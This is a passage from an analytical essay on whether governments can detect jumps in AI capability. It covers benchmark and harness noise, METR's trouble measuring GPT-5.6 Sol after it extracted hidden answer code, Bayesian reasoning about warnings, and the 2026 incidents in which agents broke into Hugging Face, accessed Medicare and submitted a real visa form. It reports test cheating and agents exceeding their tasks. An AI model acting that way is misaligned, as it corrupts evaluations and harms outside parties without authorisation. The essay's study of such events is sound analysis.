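| Compute | Well before training | Ordinary growth, or more customers to serve |
| Laboratories' accounts of AI doing research | During development | Enthusiasm, or a wish to impress investors |
| Outside tests before release, including cyber tests | Days or weeks before release | Cheating, or tasks that are too short |
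| Benchmarks and time horizons | At release or soon after | Faulty tasks, or more helpful test software |
| Indexes that combine many benchmarks | After several releases | A change in the tests they combine |
| Effects such as newly found software flaws | Months after people start using the model | More people looking |

The table shows that early evidence is of little use for predicting what a model will be able to do, and that better evidence arrives late.

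### One model with several scores

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, shows how much a score can depend on the testers' software. ARC Prize, a foundation that designs reasoning tests, ran it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

ARC Prize had used two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each task, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condensed long histories. The harness mattered more than how much reasoning the testers asked for. Astra scored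 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Within the Standard harness, more effort didn't always raise the score, which was 35.2% at no effort and 17.5% at low effort.

Both results are valid. The lower one is a fair comparison with other companies' models, and the higher one is closer to what a customer with OpenAI's own tools could expect. The confusion began when people compared scores from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the widely shared comparison was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it also printed the comparison without this caveat. About 55 of the 92 points between the two scores remain when both models use the same harness, and the other 37 come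 from changing the harness.

Five weeks before Astra, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained how to avoid this mistake. It showed that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history had tripled Sol's score.

In this case the noise exaggerated a real change. A gain of 55 points in the same harness is very large, and ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change". It declined to call Astra artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The result also contradicted what the test's designers had expected before they launched ARC-AGI-3, which was that a model might solve a game but would need many more moves than a person. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of the levels.

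METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its usual harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The 50% time horizon depended on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
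| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or between four and five doublings. METR's earlier results had shown the horizon doubling about every four months, so the choice of scoring rule alone moves the estimate by about a year and a half of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. The highest figure would instead make Sol an enormous jump.

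Because the measurement was poor, METR sensibly relied on its prior. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. Epoch AI's figures support that judgment, since they put Sol slightly below Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released a month earlier. But an analyst who uses the trend to settle every unclear measurement will probably be wrong about the first model that departs from it, just as Zeira's conception failed in 1973 after being right about several earlier crises.

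Other tests contain errors. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair real software. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems that models often failed. The audit found that at least 59.4% of these had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. In June Epoch AI issued a corrected version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, to address errors in 42% of them. Flawed checks hide progress by rejecting correct work, while a model that has seen the published answer can pass without being able to solve the problem. Correcting a test can also raise scores when no model has changed.

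Models may also behave differently in a test from how they behave in ordinary use.

### Measures near their trend, and one above it

Any one faulty test should have less effect on a composite index. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on a scale where GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. That trend would put the record at about 161.7 on 9 June 2026, the day Claude Fable 5 set a new record of 162.5. The index therefore shows no jump in the ten months after GPT-5.

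Epoch AI's scores could not have shown a small jump. The 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, more than five months of progress at the usual pace. If the pace doubled tomorrow, from 14 points a year to 28, the record would take nearly three months to rise 3.2 points above the old trend, about the distance from the middle of that interval to its edge. In a longer series, Epoch AI has found one real change of this size, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. An analyst in the summer of 2024 would have had too few models released since April to see it.

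A composite score can also hide a jump in one skill. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, gave Astra 53 on its index, only 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol and level with Claude Fable 5.1. In a simple average of ten tests, a 55-point gain on one test adds 5.5 points if the other nine do not change. A 6-point gain could therefore reflect either a small improvement everywhere or a huge one in a single skill. Someone worried about a particular danger, such as automated hacking, needs to watch the test of that skill.

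The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this for hacking. In each task of its main set, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system, and AISI estimates how long an expert would need. In November 2025 it calculated that the length of task models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. A doubling time of 8 months multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 in a year, and one of 4.7 months by about 5.9. Then came Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both substantially exceeded even the faster trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

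This is better evidence of a jump than any single benchmark leap, because AISI had a trend on record before the new models arrived. The trend also didn't depend on any one model, since leaving out any single model changed the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0. AISI still considers it unclear whether the two models began a faster trend or were an isolated break.

The size of the break is much less certain than its existence. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text each model could process per task. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. A model able to do 15 hours of expert work and one able to do 150 would both pass nearly everything, so the likelihood ratio between the two in the detection formula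 is about 1, and repeating the test would not help.

AISI also tested a later checkpoint (a newer saved version) of Mythos Preview. It took over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulated attack, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10. A government that waits for product launches could miss this kind of increase in capability.

METR has tried to extend its scale to longer tasks. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from a new set of tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. This is close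 to the earlier pace, so it looks like fast ordinary progress rather than a jump.

Models did much worse on tasks whose answers nobody can check automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

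The technology writer Ramez Naam draws a stronger conclusion from this gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real work, based on records of how people inside OpenAI and Google use AI. The length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than expected from extrapolating METR's chart. If he is right, many apparent warnings about AI doing research by itself are false alarms.

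His evidence deserves weight because it comes from the work itself, but it includes little or nothing from Anthropic, where METR found the speed-up. It also bears on some dangers more than others, because a research plan may take months to judge, whereas an attempt to break into a computer succeeds or fails within hours. Scores on checkable tasks should therefore be a better guide to a model's hacking ability than to its research ability. But AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so even the hacking scores may overstate what a model could do against a guarded target.

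### How far one leap should change a forecast

Suppose that one major release in twenty is a genuine jump, a prior of 5%, and that a large gain on a well-known benchmark accompanies 60% of genuine jumps and 20% of ordinary releases. Ordinary models can also make such gains through a new harness, a faulty test or training aimed at that test. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2, or 3.

The prior odds of a jump are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying them by 3 gives odds of 3 to 19, which is a probability of 3/22, or about 14%. An analyst who sees the leap should consider a jump nearly three times as likely as before, but a false alarm is still more likely.

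A second leap from the same model should count as much as the first only if the two are independent. *GPT-6 Astra*, which OpenAI published on the day it launched the model, claimed 98% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking. If a second leap were independent of the first, it would again multiply the odds by 3, raising them to 9 to 19, a probability of about 32%.

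But the two leaps may share a cause. One company trained the model, chose its settings and picked which results to announce. If an ordinary model leapt on one test because its developer gave it a better memory between requests, it will probably leap on other tests where memory helps. Suppose that after a first leap, a second follows 80% of the time if the jump is genuine and 60% if it is not. The second leap then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.33, which raises the odds to 4 to 19 and the probability to about 17%, three points higher than after the first leap. If a shared cause made the second leap certain whether or not the jump was genuine, the second leap would not change the probability at all.

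| Evidence about one model | Likelihood ratio of the new evidence | Probability of a jump |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5% |
| First benchmark leap | 3 | 14% |
| Second leap, if independent | 3 | 32% |
| Second leap, with shared causes | 1.33 | 17% |
| First leap, then an ordinary gain on a broad index | 0.5 | 7% |

Results from an outside group that ran its own unpublished tasks in its own harness would be stronger evidence, because this would remove several of the shared causes. A leap there might deserve nearly the full ratio of 3. Disappointing results also count. If a modest gain on a broad index, like Astra's 6 points, is half as likely after a genuine jump as after an ordinary release, it brings the 14% back down to about 7%.

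These probabilities are all invented, and the 20% is the hardest to estimate. Someone would have to choose a test that people had been watching, then list the ordinary releases of the past few years and count how many produced a leap on it. Suppose there are 40 benchmarks, and each has an independent 5% chance in any year of showing a leap for reasons unrelated to a jump. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, so an analyst who looks for a leap on any benchmark will find one in most quiet years. Forecasters who expect a jump therefore need to choose their indicators in advance as much as intelligence officers do.

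### Is AI easier to watch than a fleet?

The theory of surprise makes three predictions about AI capability jumps. If a jump comes, historians will find signs that preceded it, since there are always some benchmark leaps to find. Those signs will have been ambiguous at the time, because a new harness, cheating or a faulty test could have explained each one. More tests alone will not remove the surprise. Handel would expect more tests to bring more noise, and tests that share a developer, harness or style of question share errors. A new test also stops distinguishing between the best models once they score near 100%.

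The case against this pessimism is that AI developers have less reason for secrecy than the Japanese navy did. They want customers and investors to see good results, so they rarely keep a finished product secret. Epoch AI's table gives scores for well over a hundred models, and anyone can see the trend. Testers can also repeat an experiment under different conditions, which nobody could do with the Japanese carriers' voyage. By running one model in two harnesses, ARC Prize separated the effect of the software from that of the model, much as Rochefort's message about Midway's water supply separated two theories about AF.

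This is a good argument about released models, but companies train and use their newest models before they sell them, and the evidence from Anthropic suggests that the difference matters. METR's assessment included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Before METR added its data, Anthropic's published estimate of the speed-up was 1.7 times the earlier rate. With the unreleased models, it rose to 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors), notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single step at Mythos on an otherwise steady trend, but he thinks the internal models rule that out.

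The evidence for a doubled pace is weaker than the headline suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. A third could be that Anthropic was catching up, since a company that starts behind can speed up without the whole field doing so. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's best model rose by about 15.5 points between the end of September 2025 and June 2026, while the highest score from any company rose by about 12.5.

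Specialists outside the company who follow published results closely had expected less. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders and policymakers find it hard to get a strong sense of the pace because most of the research happens inside the leading laboratories.

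The public still cannot check what METR saw, so outside analysts cannot test its judgment. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, similar to the reason for guarding the Purple decrypts.

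A company's public wording can also leave out information in its private estimate. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. A reader of the public statement could reasonably have assumed a figure further below two.

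METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the alarm should have sounded, even though they had the same internal data and a threshold fixed beforehand.

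Even a released model can be hard for outsiders to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5's safeguards interfered with independent evaluations. On about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, an older model answered in its place. The article's evaluators could not test Mythos 5 at all because it was not on public sale. On 9 November, Anthropic again released one model widely, Fable 5.2, and kept the less restricted Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations. The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO* points out that the benchmark figures for both came from Anthropic's own evaluations.

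Levite and Kahn would recognise the remedy, which is to find a better source rather than read the public scores more cleverly. METR gained such a source by spending eleven weeks inside Anthropic at the company's invitation.

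## Would officials believe a warning of an AI jump?

A source like METR helps a government only if officials believe its findings. Betts's account of surprise attack suggests that they often won't. If the same holds for AI, specialists will notice a jump first and warn officials, who will then find reasons to wait. DeepSeek's R1 seems at first to fit this pattern, since Langan Riekhof and Lin describe it as a shock to American policymakers but not to most AI researchers.

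### What DeepSeek had already published

DeepSeek began in May 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund. According to Ball's *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (2025), AI researchers had thought well of its papers and models for at least a year before R1. The company released a preview of R1 in November 2024 and V3, the language model on which it built R1, in December. It claimed that V3 had cost $5.5 million to train. That figure leaves out the chips, the data centre and the staff, but American companies were spending tens or hundreds of millions on training. R1 came out on 20 January 2025 and roughly matched OpenAI's four-month-old o1 on tests of science, mathematics and programming.

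In Stanford HAI's *How Disruptive Is DeepSeek?* (2025), the computer scientist Christopher Manning argued that R1 should not have surprised anyone who followed open-source AI, because of the preview and V3's low cost. The political scientist Amy Zegart recalled in a Hoover Institution podcast (2025) that R1 had surprised investors and the CIA but none of Stanford's AI faculty. Her host, Elizabeth Economy, had been at a meeting where the people from American AI companies were not surprised either, but she and some of the other China specialists were.

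Manning, Zegart and Economy all spoke after the event, so hindsight bias may have affected their accounts. Other specialists remembered it differently. Ball wrote that when o1 appeared, many observers thought OpenAI's method was years ahead of any foreign competitor's. Russ Altman, a Stanford bioengineer, called DeepSeek's savings from better software an "unexpected demonstration". The preview is better evidence than anyone's memory because it is dated. It shows that a careful reader could have known, about two months ahead, that a Chinese company was close to o1, but it does not show that most researchers knew.

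In these accounts, no official received a warning and doubted it, so R1 is a poor example of the failure Betts described. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame too little contact between officials and researchers, and a failure of imagination. American controls had restricted China's access to the best chips, and China specialists did not consider that engineers might respond by writing software to suit the chips they had. Programmers had known this technique for decades but largely stopped using it while chips were improving quickly. The China specialists' mistake was much the same as Cherwell's about the V-2.

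Some officials took AI seriously before most people did. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, says that he and others joined the government already convinced that computing power would be decisive. They spent 2021 and 2022 preparing the chip controls, before ChatGPT made AI famous. As officials themselves, they did not have to persuade a sceptical superior to take AI seriously. But believing early did not guarantee a good response. Ball explains that a flaw in the 2022 rules allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell China chips nearly as good as the ones the government meant to restrict. DeepSeek bought large numbers of them before the government corrected the rules in 2023.

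### Was the alarm over R1 a false one?

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its value by about $600 billion. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied within days that DeepSeek's progress was on trend. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* reports his reasoning. The cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's V3 was also worse than the best American models of a year earlier, a gap Amodei estimated was worth a factor of two in cost. He therefore expected an ordinary Chinese model of V3's quality to cost about an eighth as much to train as those American models.

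Amodei's figures can be checked against each other. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (Willison, 2025) quotes him as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $20 million to $40 million, DeepSeek's $5.5 million was about a quarter to a seventh as much, which is within the trend. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the people who were shocked had missed many of the earlier steps.

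He thought the only new thing was that the first company to show the expected savings was Chinese. But officials had misjudged China. According to Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, the earlier assumption was that American AI was far ahead. R1 could therefore be an ordinary technical step and still be a good reason to revise an estimate of China's AI capability.

Two claims about the American lead in AI were circulating: that it had disappeared, and that it was much shorter than Washington had supposed. Officials who dismissed the first claim were right. Tufts University's *What We've Learned from the DeepSeek AI Shock, a Year Later* reports that American firms still led in chips, model quality and sales, and that the stock market had more than recovered. But officials who also dismissed the second claim would have been wrong for more than a year. Manning put the lead at six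 months at most, and The Cipher Brief (2026) gives later estimates of three to seven months, although nobody outside China knows how good its unreleased models are.

The people offering reassurance had interests too. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei used the same essay to ask for stricter chip controls. A critic on the Hugging Face website remarked in *Anthropic CEO* that Amodei played down DeepSeek's technology and then argued strongly for keeping ahead of the government behind it. Willison noticed that Amodei never mentioned that DeepSeek let anyone download its models, which Anthropic does not. None of this makes Amodei's arithmetic wrong, but readers had to take his word for what Sonnet had cost.

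Zegart raised the possibility of a hostile government announcing a false breakthrough to damage a rival's markets, and she thought a surprise announcement would work best. Officials therefore have good reason to check a claimed jump before reacting to it. Checking was easy with R1 because DeepSeek had published the model, but it would be much harder with a system that outsiders could not test.

### Who learned of the 2026 incidents, and when

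Betts's prediction assumes that the specialists know first, but in the summer of 2026 they did not always know what their own systems had done. During a test of hacking skill, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's incident report, the attack took place on 11–13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI did not conclude until the 20th that its agents were probably responsible, so the victim and the public knew about the break-in before the developer knew it had caused it.

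Another incident involved access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September. In a third case, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

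| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When outsiders heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from the victim |
| Australian Medicare | June | August | 10 September |
| US visa forms | May and August | By 8 October | 8 October (State Department), 9 October (public) |

Other companies have had similar delays. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that AI firms often disclosed such incidents weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Until a company discloses an incident, officials may have no warning to believe or dismiss. In the Medicare case, at least part of the delay came before OpenAI itself knew, so a rule requiring companies to report at once would not have removed that part.

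The visa applications show that the model went beyond its task, but they are very little evidence of whether models have become much more capable, because submitting a form on a public website is not difficult. The State Department processed none of the applications. The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence of capability. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, writes that the agents carried out more than 17,000 actions by themselves before Hugging Face contained them.

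The former CISA head argues that such incidents are easy to dismiss because none caused serious harm, and compares them with the signs before the September 2001 attacks, the Challenger space shuttle explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. All four cases ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often similar signs appear and no disaster follows. The comparison is still a useful reminder that until a harmful incident happens, a government has only harmless ones to learn from.

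Counting incidents could mislead officials in the opposite direction. Suppose AI agents exceed their instructions in 50 notable cases every quarter, and companies report 5 of them. If the government then persuades companies to report 30, known cases will rise sixfold even though the agents' behavior hasn't changed. An official who used the total as an indicator would raise a false alarm soon after reporting improved.

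### The laboratories' warnings and the president's reply

In September 2026 the heads of the leading laboratories gave more general warnings. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, which Congress would have to pass. Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the pace needed controlling. The two men briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, according to the Associated Press.

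Axios reported that President Trump had by then rejected the idea of guardrails, saying that the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) describes its principles as voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding". The Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026) points out that the accord commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems, but not to telling a regulator about them or meeting any deadline.

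This looks much more like the pattern Betts described. Warnings from people who knew the technology reached the head of government, and he declined to do most of what they asked. Whether he was wrong depends partly on how strong the warnings were as evidence.

### Reasons to doubt the warnings

An AI company may benefit when its head warns that its products are dangerously powerful. The claim that they are powerful may appeal to customers and investors, and strict rules may be easier for a large company to bear than for a small competitor. Suppose the head of a company would warn publicly with a probability of 90% if a jump were coming and 60% if it were not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so an official who had put the probability of a jump at 5% should raise it only to about 7%.

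A warning is more convincing if the speaker stands to lose something by giving it. NDTV reported in September that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned before his shares in the company vested, warning that AI could kill everyone. His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere but weaker evidence that he was right, because the laboratories employ thousands of people and a few would probably resign over such fears even if the fears were unfounded. Anthropic reported the visa applications less than three weeks before it filed for a public share offering, when bad publicity was unwelcome, although it may have preferred that investors hear about them early.

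A warning is also more informative when its source sometimes gives reassurance. An appointed devil's advocate objects to everything, but Amodei told people not to be alarmed by R1's technology, which gives his alarm in 2026 more weight. However, both statements suited Anthropic when he made them, so an official can reasonably discount them.

Failed predictions are another reason for doubt. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of a language model, GPT-2, for fear that people would misuse it, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. An official who remembered these cases might discount the next alarm, as the cry-wolf effect would suggest. However, some forecasts cannot yet be counted as failures. An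 essay by Amodei, quoted in the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei*, predicts AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, most likely in 2026–2027, and it will be more than a year before anyone can say that he was wrong.

Officials also hear experts contradict each other. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts and from superforecasters, people with very good records in forecasting competitions. Among those who expected AGI before 2100, the median expert put it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In July 2026, the forecast on the site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence.

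Part of the gap comes from definitions. FRI asked about a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a demanding standard. Some of the disagreement is real, but an official doesn't need to wait for the experts to settle it. Suppose he trusts two experts equally, and one thinks there is a 70% chance of a dangerous capability within four years while the other thinks 10%. His estimate should be 40%. If he waits for them to agree, he is acting as if the second expert were certainly right.

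The last reason is that acting on a warning has drawbacks, which for American officials include the risk of losing ground to China. In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment called China the most capable competitor in AI and warned that it meant to overtake the United States by 2030. An official who takes that seriously will want American companies to go faster, but the heads of those companies were asking to slow down, so the official could believe both warnings and be unable to act on both.

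Even a welcome warning may not lead to much. The Cipher Brief reports that in January the Pentagon adopted a strategy declaring that moving too slowly on AI was now riskier than moving imperfectly, but that the budget did not follow. Officials under Biden had responded similarly to a different warning. In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a discussion of Ezra Klein's New York Times interview with Buchanan, Buchanan explains that his colleagues were laying a foundation for something that would arrive after they left office and that the next team would have to deal with. Grabo described leaders who wait one more day for the next report. Buchanan accepted the forecast, but his colleagues left much of the decision to the next government.

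These reasons for doubt are much better grounds for rejecting some requests than others. Suppose that slowing the whole industry would do a fifth as much harm as it would prevent if the danger were real. Slowing it would then be worthwhile only if the danger were more than 20% likely. If requiring companies to report incidents did a thousandth as much harm as it would prevent, the threshold would be 0.1%. A president who distrusts Altman and Amodei can reasonably refuse to slow AI down on their word, but his distrust is hardly a reason not to find out what their systems are doing. Yet the main American centre for testing AI has a yearly budget of $15 million, according to Delo, while Britain's AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million. The American centre has the smaller budget although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

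### Experts who expect too little

Betts mostly worried about leaders who reject correct estimates. Specialists' estimates may also be wrong, and in AI they may be too cautious. FRI noted in another 2026 report that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. METR's team and Greenblatt also had not expected the speed-up at Anthropic. An official who ignores the companies because they have something to sell, and relies on the typical independent expert, may therefore avoid the companies' bias but underestimate progress.

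It is hard to know how far to correct for this. If test results that forecasters had expected in four years came in two, one might halve all their remaining estimates, which would move the median expert's date from 2050, 24 years away, to 2038. But if Naam is right about the gap between test scores and real work, the FRI experts could be expecting high scores too late and still be about right on AGI. The correction should therefore be larger for hacking than for the ability to do every professional's job.

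FRI's experts wrote down their forecasts before the results came in, so readers can see that their expectations were too low. The recollections of R1 lack this advantage, since neither the officials who expected a long American lead nor the researchers who say they did not expect one seem to have left a comparable record. Schelling's complaint about a poverty of expectations in 1941 applies to the experts as well as the officials, although the experts underestimated the results, whereas planners in 1941 had hardly considered the attack at all.

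### What governments have done since October 2026

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group is called the Super Intelligence Force because the White House calls AI "super intelligence". It has 120 days to make recommendations, until about the start of February 2027.

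The force's first real test came four days later, when Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications. By the next day, the force had declared that companies must disclose and remedy such incidents as a matter of national security (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the statement named no penalties, and according to Delo, no federal law requires companies to report AI safety incidents.

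The administration had refused a general warning in September and answered a specific incident within a day in October, as Dahl's theory would predict. But the comparison is imperfect, because the attack on Hugging Face in July was much more serious than twenty unfinished visa applications and brought no such demand for almost three months. Officials may have reacted because the website belonged to the government, or because incidents had been accumulating and the new force needed something to do.

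The force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. According to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), it asked the president's science advisers to study how to protect computer networks and essential services, how to guard against biological threats and other harmful uses of peaceful technology, and how to keep AI models under control and hold someone responsible for them. It also put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of designing a way for companies to report incidents. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter proposes examining whether companies should be legally required to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. Some Democrats in Congress doubted that a task force could substitute for legally binding rules.

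The next day three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the agencies define an incident as significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises its operator's controls. They define a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This second definition should make harmless events harder to dismiss. The agencies also advise companies to design their controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes, so at least some officials already expect this danger.

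Clayton went further on 17 October, saying that a company whose product hacks a website is responsible for the hack and that the force was considering mandatory reporting. His position is unusual because he oversees the intelligence agencies that would warn of a danger and also chairs the group that recommends what to do about it. This leaves fewer steps between a warning and a decision, but if he becomes committed to a policy, his analysts may hesitate to send him evidence against it.

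Michael has been more worried about legislation. The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports that on 4 November he promised a list of the laws that already apply to AI laboratories. He said the public needed confidence in the companies, or Congress might write a rule that could "kill the industry". Langan Riekhof and Lin observe that blaming a lack of warning lets policymakers avoid responsibility for their own inaction. There were delays at OpenAI and Anthropic, but a government that prefers voluntary reporting has also accepted some of the risk of being told late.

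On 5 November the Justice Department announced an AI task force of its own. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its founding memorandum deals mainly with foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI. The traditional theory of warning works best for familiar enemies like these, who have intentions. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions during a test fits the department's purpose less easily.

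Delo reports that the Chinese government sent officials into AI laboratories to discuss possibly limiting the release of the most advanced models. But some Chinese agencies lack technical skill, and many of the best experts work in institutes that have no power to demand access to a company's models. In September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, with more talks due in November, but the channel will be of little use if neither government hears about incidents in its own country.

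Clayton's force met again on 12 November and discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report attacks that use AI without fear of legal consequences. The 2015 American law that protects companies when they share information about such threats is due to expire in December.

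## Better detection or preparation for surprise?

Most measures that governments took or proposed in autumn 2026 would let officials learn sooner what AI systems had done. Wohlstetter, however, ended *Pearl Harbor* by advising governments to expect ambiguous evidence rather than count on strategic warning. She thought they should decide in advance what they could usefully do in response, so that their plans would work without certainty.

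*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* applies this to present-day military planning. American intelligence agencies rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, and planners who wait for unambiguous warning are in effect waiting for high confidence. Copple wants plans that start from weaker evidence and from what an adversary's forces are ready to do.

Levite and Kahn would instead look for better sources. If Handel was right that surprise will come anyway, a government may gain more by learning to recover from it. With AI, officials have to divide their money between getting earlier notice of a capability jump and limiting the damage from one nobody noticed.

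### The case for finding out sooner

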